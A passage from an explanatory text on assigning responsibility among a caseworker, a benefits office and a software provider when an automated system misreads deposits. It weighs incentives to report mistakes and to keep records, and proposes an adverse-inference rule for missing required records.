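| The office | Managers record their own checks and the company's mistakes; staff can report their errors | Managers leave out warnings that they ignored |
| The office and the provider | Each records its own tests and the other's mistakes | Each leaves out what it knew about the fault, and when |

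Holding the caseworker responsible gives her a reason to check carefully, but also to protect herself, for example by opening every document for a few seconds or sending every doubtful claim to her supervisor. She will be reluctant to report that she has been misreading deposits for weeks, although the office needs this information to find the other claimants affected. Meanwhile, the managers, who control her workload and chose the system, have little reason to change either one.

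If the office answers instead, responsibility lies with the people who can change the staffing, the instructions and the contract. Caseworkers can admit mistakes more freely, but some may become careless. The office can discipline anyone who skips a check that she had the time and means to carry out. More seriously, written warnings become dangerous to managers. An email from April about misread deposits would prove that they knew, so they may prefer to discuss such things by phone.

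Sharing responsibility with the provider fits the facts best if the provider's instructions caused the error. The provider can correct the fault for all its customers at once, and it has a reason to keep test results that could clear it. But the office and the provider can spend years blaming each other, and the claimant should not have to wait. If the rent help is worth 300 euros a month, the office should pay her the 2,100 euros for seven months straight away, then recover the provider's share under their contract.

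This arrangement still gives both organisations a reason to lose unfavourable records. A court or panel could remove much of that incentive by assuming that a missing record would have counted against whoever had a duty to keep it. For instance, if the company could not produce its tests of version 3.2, the panel would assume that they had revealed the problem with deposits. The rule should cover only records that the law or the contract required, because people can innocently lack a document they were never told to keep. It should not apply to the caseworker, who controls neither the log nor how long the office keeps it.
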